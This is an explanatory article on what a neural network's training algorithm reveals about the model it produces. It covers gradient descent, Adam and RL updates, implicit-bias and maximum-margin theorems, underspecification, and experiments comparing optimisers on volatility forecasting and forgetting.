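# What the training algorithm of a neural network reveals about the behaviour of the model it produces

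## What a training algorithm is and what it could tell us

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. For example, it may turn a photograph into a label, or a stretch of text into a probability for every word that could come next. A computer finds the weights by running a training algorithm over many examples. A programmer can write this algorithm down in a few pages, but the network may have billions of weights, and looking at them is a poor way to find out what it will do with a new input. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the network by studying the algorithm that trained it.

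### One step of training

Most networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The layers, the units and the connections between them make up the architecture. Once a programmer has chosen the architecture, the weights determine what output the network gives for each input. The weights usually start out random, so an untrained network's outputs are meaningless.

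Training needs a measure of error, and the loss is that measure: one number, computed on the training examples, that falls as the network's answers improve. Take a network with a single weight *w* that predicts *w* times its input, and a single training example with input 2 and correct answer 6. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2*w* − 6)², which is 16 when *w* is 1. The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, together with how steeply it rises. With one weight it is just the slope, here −16. Gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

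$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} - \text{step size} \times \text{gradient}$$

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss drops from 16 to 5.76. More steps bring *w* toward 3 and the loss toward zero. Starting again from 1 with a step size of 0.3, *w* overshoots to 5.8 and the loss climbs to 31.36, so the step size, also called the learning rate, matters a good deal. A network with a billion weights follows the same formula, with a gradient that has a billion entries.

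The optimiser is the part of the training procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and plain gradient descent is the simplest one. Computing the gradient over the whole training set before every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead. The update formula is the same, but each step follows a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and the path the weights take depends on which examples are drawn and when.

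Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, changes the formula itself. For every weight it keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) writes the step out as follows, with *g* for the current gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

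Here γ is the step size, the two β's control how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* largely removes the effect of a gradient's scale on the step. If the gradient for one weight stays at 100 and the gradient for another stays at 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight ten thousand times as far as the second. Under Adam the ratio of *m* to √*v* is close to 1 for both, so they move about equally. If a gradient keeps flipping sign from batch to batch, *m* stays near zero while √*v* does not, and the weight barely moves. Kingma and Ba note that multiplying any one weight's gradient by a constant therefore leaves Adam's course unchanged. A decade later, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still ranks Adam among the most commonly used optimisers of its type.

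### How a language model gets its training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the actual next token throughout an enormous body of text. The objective is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for both objectives, except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the response, given the prompt. The two stages differ mostly in the text they use.

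Reinforcement learning (RL) departs further from this pattern, because the model now produces its own training examples. It samples an output, a scoring program or a second model assigns the output a reward, and the optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Most methods for doing this belong to the policy-gradient family, "policy" being the RL word for the model as a chooser of actions. The usual estimate of the gradient, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives it, is

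$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}\left[\hat A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, *s* for the prompt and any text so far, *a* for what the model sampled, and π for the probability it gave to that sample. Â is the advantage: how much better the sample scored than some baseline. The optimiser moves the weights along this gradient instead of against it, since the aim is now to raise a number.

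If a model answers a question four times and only one answer is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, which gives 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The size of the effect on a probability can be calculated for a model with a single weight *w* that says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−*w*). If that probability is 0.10 and the model samples "yes" with an advantage of 1, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9, and one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability to about 0.21. An advantage of −1 would lower it to about 0.04.

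*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average but reduces its variance, so fewer samples give a usable estimate. The paper also notes that a favourable return reinforces all the actions that led to it. For a language model, this means every token of a well-scored answer is reinforced, including tokens that had nothing to do with the score, unless the method assigns credit more finely. An answer the model never samples contributes no term to the gradient estimate, however good it would have been.

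The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. *PPO-CMA* (2018) describes the optimiser as fitting the model to its own samples, much as in supervised training, with each sample weighted by its advantage. A negative weight pushes the model away from the sample.

Real training recipes are messier than the textbook order of pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now have a "midtraining" stage after pretraining. Their own midtraining stage runs for hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly of software-engineering material. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a model known for its step-by-step reasoning, went through two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by RL, and the examples for the second round of fine-tuning came from the best outputs of the RL model.

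In all these recipes, each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, as *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes. Early choices can therefore affect later stages. Singhal and colleagues warn that very long fine-tuning can make a model respond worse to later RL, and the title of *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an effect of the pretraining step size on fine-tuning results.

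### What the algorithm leaves open

Saying that training caused a behaviour explains very little, because that is true of nearly everything a network does. It helps to split training into its ingredients. The training algorithm consists of the objective or reward, the way of sampling training examples, and the update rule. Architecture, data and initial weights are separate ingredients. Other writers divide these ingredients differently. For example, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list the loss function and the learning algorithm as separate items among the things programmers specify, along with the number of layers and the connections.

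The split matters most for RL on language models, where the initial weights come from a pretrained model that already has tendencies of its own. A tendency seen after RL may come from the reward, or it may come from pretraining and have been amplified by the reward. An observer who knew every detail of the RL algorithm could not determine which from the algorithm alone.

Low loss also does not settle what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a model might read two sensors, multiply each reading by its own weight and add the results. During training the sensors always agree, and the right answer is twice their common reading. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. If the second sensor then breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 1, these three models answer 1, 2 and 5. Large networks often have far more weights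 than the data can determine, so they have many more solutions that reach the same loss but behave differently. Something other than the loss must determine which one training produces, and the optimiser is one candidate.

Researchers call this underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a problem for trust in the whole field. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by training sets of models to perform alike on familiar kinds of input and differently on unfamiliar ones. The more such models the method can produce, the further the task is from having a unique solution. The paper concludes that a good test score on familiar data does not reliably predict performance on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. Even a good score on unfamiliar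 data may be luck.

### Is it enough to understand the code?

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a network that recognises objects is much easier to understand through the code that produces it than through the properties of the trained network, such as which unit responds to what. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network holds its knowledge of those objects in millions of weights. They were mainly interested in the brain, and conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be much simpler than the brains those rules produce. They argued that neuroscience should therefore shift its attention to those rules.

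The argument depends on the code being much shorter than the weights, because human understanding, at least so far, seems to need a description short enough to hold in mind. But the hundred lines are short partly because they leave out the photographs the network learns from. The same code run on X-rays would produce a network with quite different knowledge. The code also specifies the architecture, so the thesis is broader than a claim about the training algorithm alone.

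Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, replied within months that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network, just as understanding physics is not the same as understanding the brain. Their reply is a set of numbered propositions that was never peer reviewed, and much of it is assertion, but one thought experiment in it seriously weakens the argument from compactness. If a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better, even though it is longer. They argue that code is different because a programmer can trace how a mistake in it affects everything downstream, which is often impossible for a mistake in the design of a deep network.

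Ierusalem and Senin ask for too much. They want a description at every level of abstraction that leaves no surprises, and they fault the statistical physics of gases for falling short of this. But statistical physics is one of the most successful theories in science, so a standard it doesn't meet is probably the wrong one for neural networks.

Kästner and Crook, writing in a philosophy of science journal, make this reply more carefully. They argue that anticipating how a system will respond to new inputs requires knowing the structure it acquired in training, not what the programmers specified beforehand. They recommend studying trained networks roughly as biologists study organisms, by taking them apart and intervening on the pieces. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. Researchers found that sticking a paper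 label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing had not made this error foreseeable, and that researchers explained it by looking inside the network, where they found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

The example is good, but someone reasoning from CLIP's objective might have guessed that the model would read labels. The objective rewarded matching pictures to text, and a picture that contains a written word will often have that word in its caption. However, this guess is easy to make after hearing about the apple.

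In a footnote to *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel makes a distinction that resolves part of the disagreement. A machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, and a person can know either without knowing the other. Lillicrap and Kording are right that the learning algorithm is the easier of the two to understand, but as their critics point out, understanding it is not the same as understanding what the system has learned. The distinction does not settle how much of the learned behaviour follows from the learning algorithm, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

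### Three questions for each case

The test that is hardest to fake is whether someone derived the behaviour from the training algorithm before looking for it. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, stresses that explanation and prediction are distinct scientific projects, even when researchers pursue them together. An explanation given after the behaviour is known may be correct, but researchers could have fitted it to the facts, and neural networks are so flexible that some plausible story about the training objective is nearly always available.

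A prediction can come true for the wrong reason, so it also matters whether changing the algorithm alone changes the behaviour. A clean way to test this is to train the same architecture on the same data from the same initial weights, once with SGD and once with Adam, for example, and compare the two models. For RL on a language model, both runs would start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the reward or the update rule. Each version needs several runs, because two runs of the same algorithm differ by chance. This gets expensive with the largest models. Some of the *K2-Horizon* models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens, and few laboratories will repeat a run of that size to test one idea about the optimiser. Such an experiment can also show that some part of the algorithm causes a behaviour without explaining why.

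Findings also differ in reach, the range of models, data and tasks for which they hold. A proof about a linear model applies to every data set that meets its assumptions, but may not apply to any language model. The result of an experiment on one family of language models may not extend to other families, because the effect may depend on something peculiar to that family's pretraining.

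## Three optimisers and one linear classifier

If a model is small enough, anyone who knows its training algorithm and training data can work out every answer it will give. One example is a classifier with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. For an input (*x*₁, *x*₂), it computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below zero. The classifier is linear because the score is a weighted sum of the inputs.

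The training set has one example, the input (3, 1), and the correct answer is "positive". Both weights start at zero. The loss is the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-s}\right)$$

Here *s* is the score on the training example. The loss is about 0.69 when the score is zero. It falls towards zero as the score rises but never reaches it, so the weights can grow forever.

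### Working out the answers by hand

The gradient of this loss is −(3, 1) divided by 1 + e^*s*. At the start it equals (−1.5, −0.5). It shrinks during training, but the entry for *w*₁ is always three times the entry for *w*₂.

Every step of gradient descent is therefore a multiple of (3, 1). With a step size of 0.5, the first step takes the weights to (0.75, 0.25) and the loss to about 0.08.

A sign-based rule moves every weight downhill by the same fixed amount, regardless of the size of its gradient entry. Both weights therefore rise together, along (1, 1). One step of 0.5 takes them to (0.5, 0.5) and the loss to about 0.13. This rule is an idealised Adam. On this example, Adam itself follows the same line if its small constant ε is zero, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor of three, which Adam's scaling cancels.

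Steepest coordinate descent changes only one weight per step, the one with the largest gradient. Here that is always *w*₁, so the weights move along (1, 0). The first step takes them to (0.75, 0) and the loss to about 0.10.

Under all three rules the loss goes to zero. Doubling both weights doubles every score and changes no answer, so only the direction of the weights matters when the classifier meets a new input. The sums for two new inputs are:

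| Rule | Direction | Score on (3, 1) | Score on (1, −2) | Score on (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 3 − 2 = 1, positive | 3 − 4 = −1, negative |
| Sign-based rule | (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 − 2 = −1, negative | 1 − 4 = −3, negative |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1, positive | 1 − 0 = 1, positive |

Every pair of rules disagrees on at least one of the new inputs. The training data cannot be used to determine which rule is right, because one example does not determine how much the second input should count.

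All three rules are forms of steepest descent. Each takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the straight-line length of the step (the ℓ2 norm). The sign-based rule uses the largest change to any single weight (the ℓ∞ norm), so moving every weight by the same amount counts as no larger a step than moving one. Coordinate descent adds up the sizes of the changes to all the weights (the ℓ1 norm), so the loss falls fastest when the whole change goes to the weight with the steepest slope.

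This example does very well on two of the questions from the previous section. We can derive the answers from the algorithm before running it, and only the update rule changed between the three models. However, the example applies to very few cases, and most of the research since 2017 has been about extending it.

### The maximum-margin theorem

With several training examples, the steps no longer all point the same way. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent ends up. Their theorem applies when the data are linearly separable, meaning some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Usually many choices do, and the resulting classifiers differ in their margin, the distance from the boundary between "positive" and "negative" to the nearest training example.

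The theorem is that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. In symbols, with *y* equal to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the weights after *t* steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every example } n$$

The vector ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every data set, so the growing term eventually dominates. An older method, the hard-margin support vector machine, is designed to find this same classifier. Gradient descent finds it even though the loss has no term for the margin. The final direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size as long as it is small enough.

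The reason is the exponential shape of the loss. Each example pushes on the weights with a force of roughly e^−*s*, where *s* is its score on the correct side. If two examples have scores of 2 and 3, the one nearer the boundary pushes about 2.7 times as hard. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 20 and 30, and the nearer example pushes about 22,000 times as hard. Late in training, almost all the change in the weights comes from the examples closest to the boundary. Soudry and colleagues show that a direction built only from those examples satisfies the conditions for the maximum margin.

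The theorem covers boundaries that pass through the origin. Programmers often add an intercept by appending a constant 1 to every input. Gradient descent then maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which gives a slightly different boundary from that of the standard support vector machine.

### Why the direction settles so slowly

If the training set also contains the input (1, 1), again with the answer "positive", the maximum-margin direction becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent starts along the sum of the two examples, (4, 2), so *w*₂ is half of *w*₁ after the first step. The contribution of (3, 1) to the gradient soon becomes negligible, and each later step adds almost the same amount to both weights. The gap between them settles at about 0.63. The ratio of *w*₂ to *w*₁ therefore approaches 1 only because both weights keep growing, and they grow like the logarithm of the number of steps.

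With a step size of 0.5, the ratio is about 0.76 after 100 steps and 0.91 after a million, and it takes tens of billions of steps to reach 0.95. The loss is already about 0.01 after 100 steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss falls like 1/*t*, while the error in the direction falls only like 1/log *t*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes late training as a period when the weights mostly get longer and slowly turn.

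On the new input (5, −6), the model gives a positive score after 100 steps and a negative score after a million. The theorem predicts the negative score because it describes endless training, so its prediction is wrong for a model stopped at step 100, even though the loss is already acceptable by then.

Soudry and colleagues used the slow growth of the weights to explain why practitioners see the loss on held-out data rise in real networks even as the error rate falls. They trained a convolutional network, a type of network for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of those images that the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A practitioner watching the loss would probably have stopped training early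 and missed this improvement. As the weights grow, every score becomes more extreme, so the misclassified images incur a larger loss even as their number falls.

The explanation for the rising loss is convincing, but the same run is weaker evidence that the margin keeps improving a network after it has fitted its training data. Most of the gain came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. The paper lists a held-out error of 8.92% at epoch 2,000, when no training errors were left, and 8.9% at epoch 4,000.

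### A different margin for each optimiser

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, extended the theorem to every rule in the steepest-descent family. If a rule measures size with the norm ‖·‖, its weights approach a direction that solves

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\ \min_n\ y_n\, w \cdot x_n$$

The final weights make the lowest score on any training example as high as possible for weights of that size. In the hand-worked example, gradient descent reaches a margin of √10, about 3.16, with weights of length 1 in the direction (3, 1). The sign-based rule reaches 4 with weights (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1. Coordinate descent reaches 3 with weights (1, 0), whose entries add up to 1. Each rule reaches its own maximum margin on the first step because there is only one training example.

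The result for coordinate descent is related to earlier work on AdaBoost, a form of coordinate descent that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. AdaBoost's good performance on new data at first puzzled researchers, who later explained it through the ℓ1 margin. However, if each step goes all the way to the lowest point along its coordinate, the step sizes can become infinite, and the weights may converge to a direction that does not maximise the ℓ1 margin.

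The choice of loss also matters. Squared error usually has a finite solution, and Gunasekar and colleagues explain that gradient descent goes to the solution closest to its starting point. In the two-sensor model from the previous section, where any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training data, gradient descent ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts from (3, 0). If the second sensor is broken and the first reads 1, the two models output 1 and 2.5. Steepest descent in other norms follows no such simple rule under squared error, and its solution can depend on the step size. The logistic loss is easier to analyse because the weights grow without limit, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

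Researchers took longer to work out which solution Adam approaches. Soudry and colleagues had trained a classifier with Adam for two million epochs and found that it did not reach gradient descent's maximum margin, but they couldn't identify what it was approaching instead. AdaGrad, an earlier optimiser that also rescales each weight's gradient, is even harder to predict. Gunasekar and colleagues found that its final direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size, even with the exponential loss.

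*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam without the constant ε converges to the maximum ℓ∞ margin, as the sign-based rule does. For suitable shrinking step sizes, its error falls like a power of *t*, much faster than the 1/log *t* rate at which gradient descent approaches its own margin.

In practice, however, programmers don't set ε to zero. The default is 10⁻⁸, and earlier proofs that included ε showed that Adam ends up at the same margin as gradient descent. Both results are correct. Once the gradients become much smaller than ε, dividing by √*v* + ε is nearly the same as dividing by a constant, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum, a version that averages recent gradients. Zhang and colleagues argue that people rarely train for that long, so the ε-free theorem describes real runs better. That seems right, but it means that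 the exact endpoint of the algorithm people run is a worse guide to real runs than the endpoint of a simplified version.

How training samples its examples can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam when each step uses a single example instead of the whole training set. For some specially constructed data sets, this version provably reaches the ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. For general data sets, the relevant measure of size depends on the data. Signum, a rule that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, reaches the ℓ∞ margin for any batch size. So even for linear classifiers, Adam's implicit bias depends on the batch size and the data, and someone who knew only the optimiser's name could predict the wrong direction.

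### The same classifier written differently

A linear classifier can also learn to give different answers if a programmer writes it in another form. In the original example, the adjustable numbers could instead be *u*₁ and *u*₂, with *w*₁ = *u*₁² and *w*₂ = *u*₂². This form allows the same classifiers as before, except those with negative weights. Gradient descent then runs with very small steps, starting with both *u*'s at 0.1 because at zero the gradient would vanish and they would never change.

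The gradient for each *u* is now proportional to *u* itself, so whichever one gets ahead also grows faster. When *w*₁ reaches 1, *w*₂ is only about 0.05, and when *w*₁ reaches 10, *w*₂ is 0.1. The direction approaches (1, 0), as it did with coordinate descent. The model therefore classifies (1, −4) as positive, whereas ordinary gradient descent gave negative, even though the optimiser, loss and data were the same.

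Gunasekar and colleagues studied the matrix version of this effect by writing a matrix of weights as the product of two other matrices, which makes the model a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers. Gradient descent on the two factors leads to a different kind of solution from gradient descent on the original matrix, often one that combines only a few simple patterns. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points to another case from earlier research, in which convolutional and fully connected linear networks can express the same functions but training leads them to different ones. One therefore needs to know the architecture as well as the optimiser to predict much about the solution.

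### What carries over to deep networks

The theorems extend to some networks with many layers and nonlinear units. These networks must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive number *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*. Rescaling the weights then leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the answers depend only on the direction of the weights, as with the linear classifier. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added inside a unit) and no skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer). Modern language models have skip connections, so the theorems do not cover them.

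Lyu and Li proved a margin result for gradient descent on homogeneous networks in 2020, and Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues generalised it to every steepest-descent rule in *Flavors of Margin* (2024). They assume infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies all its training data correctly, a smoothed version of the optimiser's margin never decreases. Any direction that the weights converge to is a KKT point of the problem of maximising that margin, meaning it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum.

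This result is much weaker than the linear theorem. A KKT point need not maximise the margin, and earlier work that Tsilivis and colleagues cite found cases where it doesn't even have the largest margin among nearby solutions. A deep network can have many KKT points that give different answers on new inputs. The theorem does not identify which one a particular run will reach, so nobody could use it to fill in a table like the one above.

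The theory does predict how the margins themselves behave, and these predictions have held up in small experiments. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine-learning research should centre on ideas, proposes margin growth after a network has fitted its data as a visible sign of the theory, and notes that Lyu and Li observed this growth on image data. Tsilivis and colleagues tested another prediction by training two-layer networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Their theory implied that Shampoo, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, should favour a margin based on the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. Shampoo did reach a larger margin of that kind than Adam or gradient descent.

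Adam behaved as the two conflicting theorems would suggest. After fitting the data, it first increased the margin that the sign-based rule maximises. Much later, and only once the loss was below 10⁻⁷, that margin shrank and the one that gradient descent maximises slowly grew. Accuracy had stopped changing long before then, and a typical run would already have ended.

A larger margin may not make a network better on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that the usual argument for linear classifiers is that statistical bounds imply that classifiers with large margins generalise well, so an optimiser that finds large margins should too. Tsilivis and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a task with a sparse solution (one with few nonzero weights), which ought to suit coordinate descent. Networks trained with coordinate descent from the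 start tended to do better on new data. But when the researchers used gradient descent until the network fitted its data and only then switched to coordinate descent, the benefit was small. They concluded that the margin alone probably doesn't explain the difference and that the early part of training, which the theorem doesn't cover, plays an important role.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of neural-network training is emerging, and they propose to call it "learning mechanics". They count the maximum-margin theorems among its solvable cases. They compare such cases to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to calculate and still helps physicists understand more complicated atoms. They start from the premise that researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight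 and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than missing information.

They expect the theory to predict mostly coarse, aggregate statistics. One example is the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. The one-weight model in the previous section had the loss (2*w* − 6)², whose curvature is 8. Gradient descent on a loss of this shape is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the step size, so the step size has to be below 0.25. That is why a step size of 0.05 worked and 0.3 made the loss climb. In a real network the curvature changes during training. When researchers train typical networks with gradient descent on the full data set, the sharpness rises to about 2 divided by the step size and then hovers there. For a step size of 0.01 that would be about 200. Anyone who knows the step size can thus predict the approximate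 sharpness of a network with a very large number of weights. However, researchers noticed this pattern before they could explain it, and they still have no quantitative explanation of the initial rise for realistic networks.

Scaling laws are another example. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data follows a power law, falling predictably as the network, the data set and the amount of computation grow. The exponent sets how quickly the loss falls, and researchers measure it by training a range of models. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably calculate the exponent from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. They also acknowledge that theory currently plays little role in everyday practice, so the title of their paper is best read as a forecast.

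Even a complete theory of this kind would leave out a lot of what people want to know about a model, because a correct average doesn't determine the individual answers. Suppose the correct answers in the two-weight example are "positive" for (1, −2) and "negative" for (1, −4). The sign-based rule and coordinate descent then each get one wrong, so their error rates are identical even though they disagree on both inputs. Similarly, a scaling law could forecast a language model's average loss very accurately without predicting how the model will answer a particular question.

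Simon and colleagues write that learning mechanics should not aim to describe everything, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. They see mechanistic interpretability, the dissection of trained networks that Kästner and Crook recommend, as complementary, and hope it will become the biology of deep learning while learning mechanics becomes the physics.

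## Networks with equal error trained by different optimisers

Researchers can use the maximum-margin theorems to work out which solution each optimiser approaches for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network. So they train one with several optimisers, check that the resulting models have about the same error, and compare the models' answers on individual inputs.

### Forecasting share-price volatility

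Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to predict the volatility of S&P 500 shares, meaning how widely each price swings within a day. They used prices from 2000 to 2024, and each model predicted the next day's volatility from the previous 100 days. They compared four architectures: a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads a sequence one step at a time) and a transformer (the architecture behind language models). They trained each one with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales a whole layer's gradient at once, and repeated all twelve combinations 13 times.

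The twelve combinations had very similar test errors, with averages between 0.575 and 0.591 on 564,795 held-out observations, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. A simple linear model did better than all of them, with 0.567. In 59 of the 66 possible pairs, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in error. The SGD runs varied a lot, which makes differences hard to detect, so some of those pairs may still differ. With a tolerance of 0.005, the researchers established that 31 of the pairs were equivalent.

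Models with equal error can still disagree, as the two-weight example showed. To measure the disagreement, Cortesi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which all three optimisers started from the same initial weights and saw the training examples in the same order. In the multilayer network, the typical errors of the SGD and Adam models differed by only 0.00002, but their forecasts differed by 0.059, about 9% of the typical error. When the same optimiser started from different initial weights, the forecasts differed by no more than 0.018 on average. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser clearly changed the forecasts more than changing the initial weights did. The exception was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where the two differences were about the same.

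These differences are real but small. Any two models' errors had a correlation of at least 0.986, so the models mostly made errors on the same shares and days. The matched experiment also used only three sets of initial weights. In the larger set of unmatched runs, the optimiser's effect clearly exceeded run-to-run variation in only four of twelve comparisons.

The models also relied on different parts of the past. The LSTM trained with Adam depended mostly on the last few days, while the one trained with Muon also depended noticeably on a band of earlier days.

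To see whether this would matter to an investor, the researchers ranked the shares every day by forecast volatility and built a portfolio from the top fifth. Between May 2020 and December 2024, which the models had not trained on, 16.5% of the portfolio was replaced each day when the multilayer network was trained with SGD, and 10.7% when it was trained with Muon. The two portfolios' returns relative to risk were almost identical before trading costs (Sharpe ratios of 0.849 and 0.850). An investor who chose between the networks by test error could have ended up trading about 50% more without knowing it.

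Nobody derived these differences in advance, and it is hard to see how anyone could have from the optimiser alone. Among the LSTMs the order was reversed, with daily turnover of 12.1% for SGD and 15.7% for Muon. The portfolio comparison used only one model per combination, so some of the gap may be chance.

The experiment also changed more than the update rule. Cortesi and colleagues tuned the step size and the weight decay (a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step) separately for each combination. In the matched experiment, the convolutional network trained for 7 epochs with SGD and 50 with the other two optimisers, and the final training losses differed slightly. The results are therefore best read as a comparison of three tuned training setups, each with a different optimiser.

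In a further experiment with a much smaller change, the researchers continued training the SGD-trained multilayer network from the same weights, once with the old step size and once with a tenth of it. If the old step size had been limiting the sharpness, the sharpness should rise with smaller steps, but if the network had settled at a minimum, it should stay the same. It rose to about 85, compared with 29 in the unchanged run. This confirmed a prediction about curvature made in advance, although the results for Adam and Muon were mixed. The forecasts of the two SGD runs also came to differ by 0.055, nearly as much as those of SGD and Adam, but nobody had predicted how they would change. The run with smaller steps also reached a lower training loss, so part of the change may come from fitting the data better.

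### Forgetting and wasted movement

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they lead to, not just for speed. Their main example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do one task while training on the next.

Their argument is about preconditioners, the matrices that optimisers multiply the gradient by before taking a step. Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it rescales each weight's gradient separately. A non-diagonal preconditioner also has entries for pairs of weights, which capture how changing one weight affects the gradient of another.

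Suppose that both weights in the two-sensor model from the first section are zero, both sensors read 1 and the correct output is 2. Raising either weight alone by 2 would fix the error. An optimiser that corrects for the curvature of each weight separately raises both by 2, so the model outputs 4 and the error is as large as before. A preconditioner that takes both weights into account together raises each by 1, so the model outputs 2. A smaller step size would also work here, but in a large network no single step size suits every direction.

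Pascanu and colleagues call this overshooting and correcting "wasteful movement". They argue that it spreads a network's internal representation over more dimensions than the task needs, so that training on a later task disturbs more of what the network has learned. A non-diagonal preconditioner should therefore produce more compact representations and less forgetting.

A full preconditioner is far too large to use. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, so its full preconditioner would have a trillion entries. Shampoo approximates it with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the rows of the layer's weight matrix and one for the columns.

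In the first experiment, the researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer on three tasks in a row. Each task used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately) and Shampoo, using ten random seeds and giving all three optimisers the same initial weights. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across the three tasks.

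Shampoo's representation also had a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activity of the hidden units varies substantially. If 100 units always rise and fall together in fixed proportions, the effective rank is 1, because one number describes them all.

The second experiment compared Adam and Shampoo on pairs of digits. The network trained on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it also forgot but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size did not eliminate this difference.

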